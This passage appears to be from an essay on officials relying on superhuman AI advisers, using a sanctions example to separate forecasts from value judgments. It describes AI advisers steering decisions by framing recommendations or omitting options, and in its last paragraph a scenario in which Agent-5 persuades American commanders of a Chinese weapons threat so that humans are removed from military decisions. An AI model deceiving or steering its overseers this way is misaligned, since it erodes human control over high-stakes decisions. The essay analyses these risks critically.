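How far officials should rely on a superhuman adviser depends on what they ask it. Suppose a minister has to choose between tough and mild sanctions. The AI forecasts that the tough ones would reduce the chance of war by $r$ percentage points more, but cost $j$ more jobs. Let $v$ be the number of jobs the minister would give up to reduce the chance of war by one point. The minister should choose tough sanctions when

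$$v \times r > j$$

If $r$ is 3 and $j$ is 60,000, the tough sanctions are worthwhile for anyone who would give up more than 20,000 jobs per point. The AI may estimate $r$ and $j$ better than any economist or diplomat, and events can at least partly test those estimates, but no later event can show whether $v$ should have been 15,000 or 25,000. Two ministers who accept the same forecasts can reasonably choose differently without either showing algorithm aversion. Hill similarly argues that AI may reduce the limits on executives' knowledge and calculation while leaving them to specify their objectives.

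Officials could hand over the choice of goals without noticing. A minister who asks for the two forecasts still has to decide what a lower risk of war is worth, but one who asks "What should I do?" and is told "Impose tough sanctions" has accepted some value of $v$ without seeing it. The same can happen when an AI drafts the list of options and leaves one out. Officials who resist AI on openly moral questions might not resist it here, because the recommendation would look technical.

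Keeping control of the goals also offers little protection if officials can't check the facts. In the scenario, Agent-5 convinces American commanders that China is using AI to build terrifying new weapons, and the commanders set aside their discomfort with removing humans from military decisions. They still want to defend the country, but they have accepted a factual claim from an adviser with its own reasons for making it. The Chinese AIs are making the same argument in Beijing.
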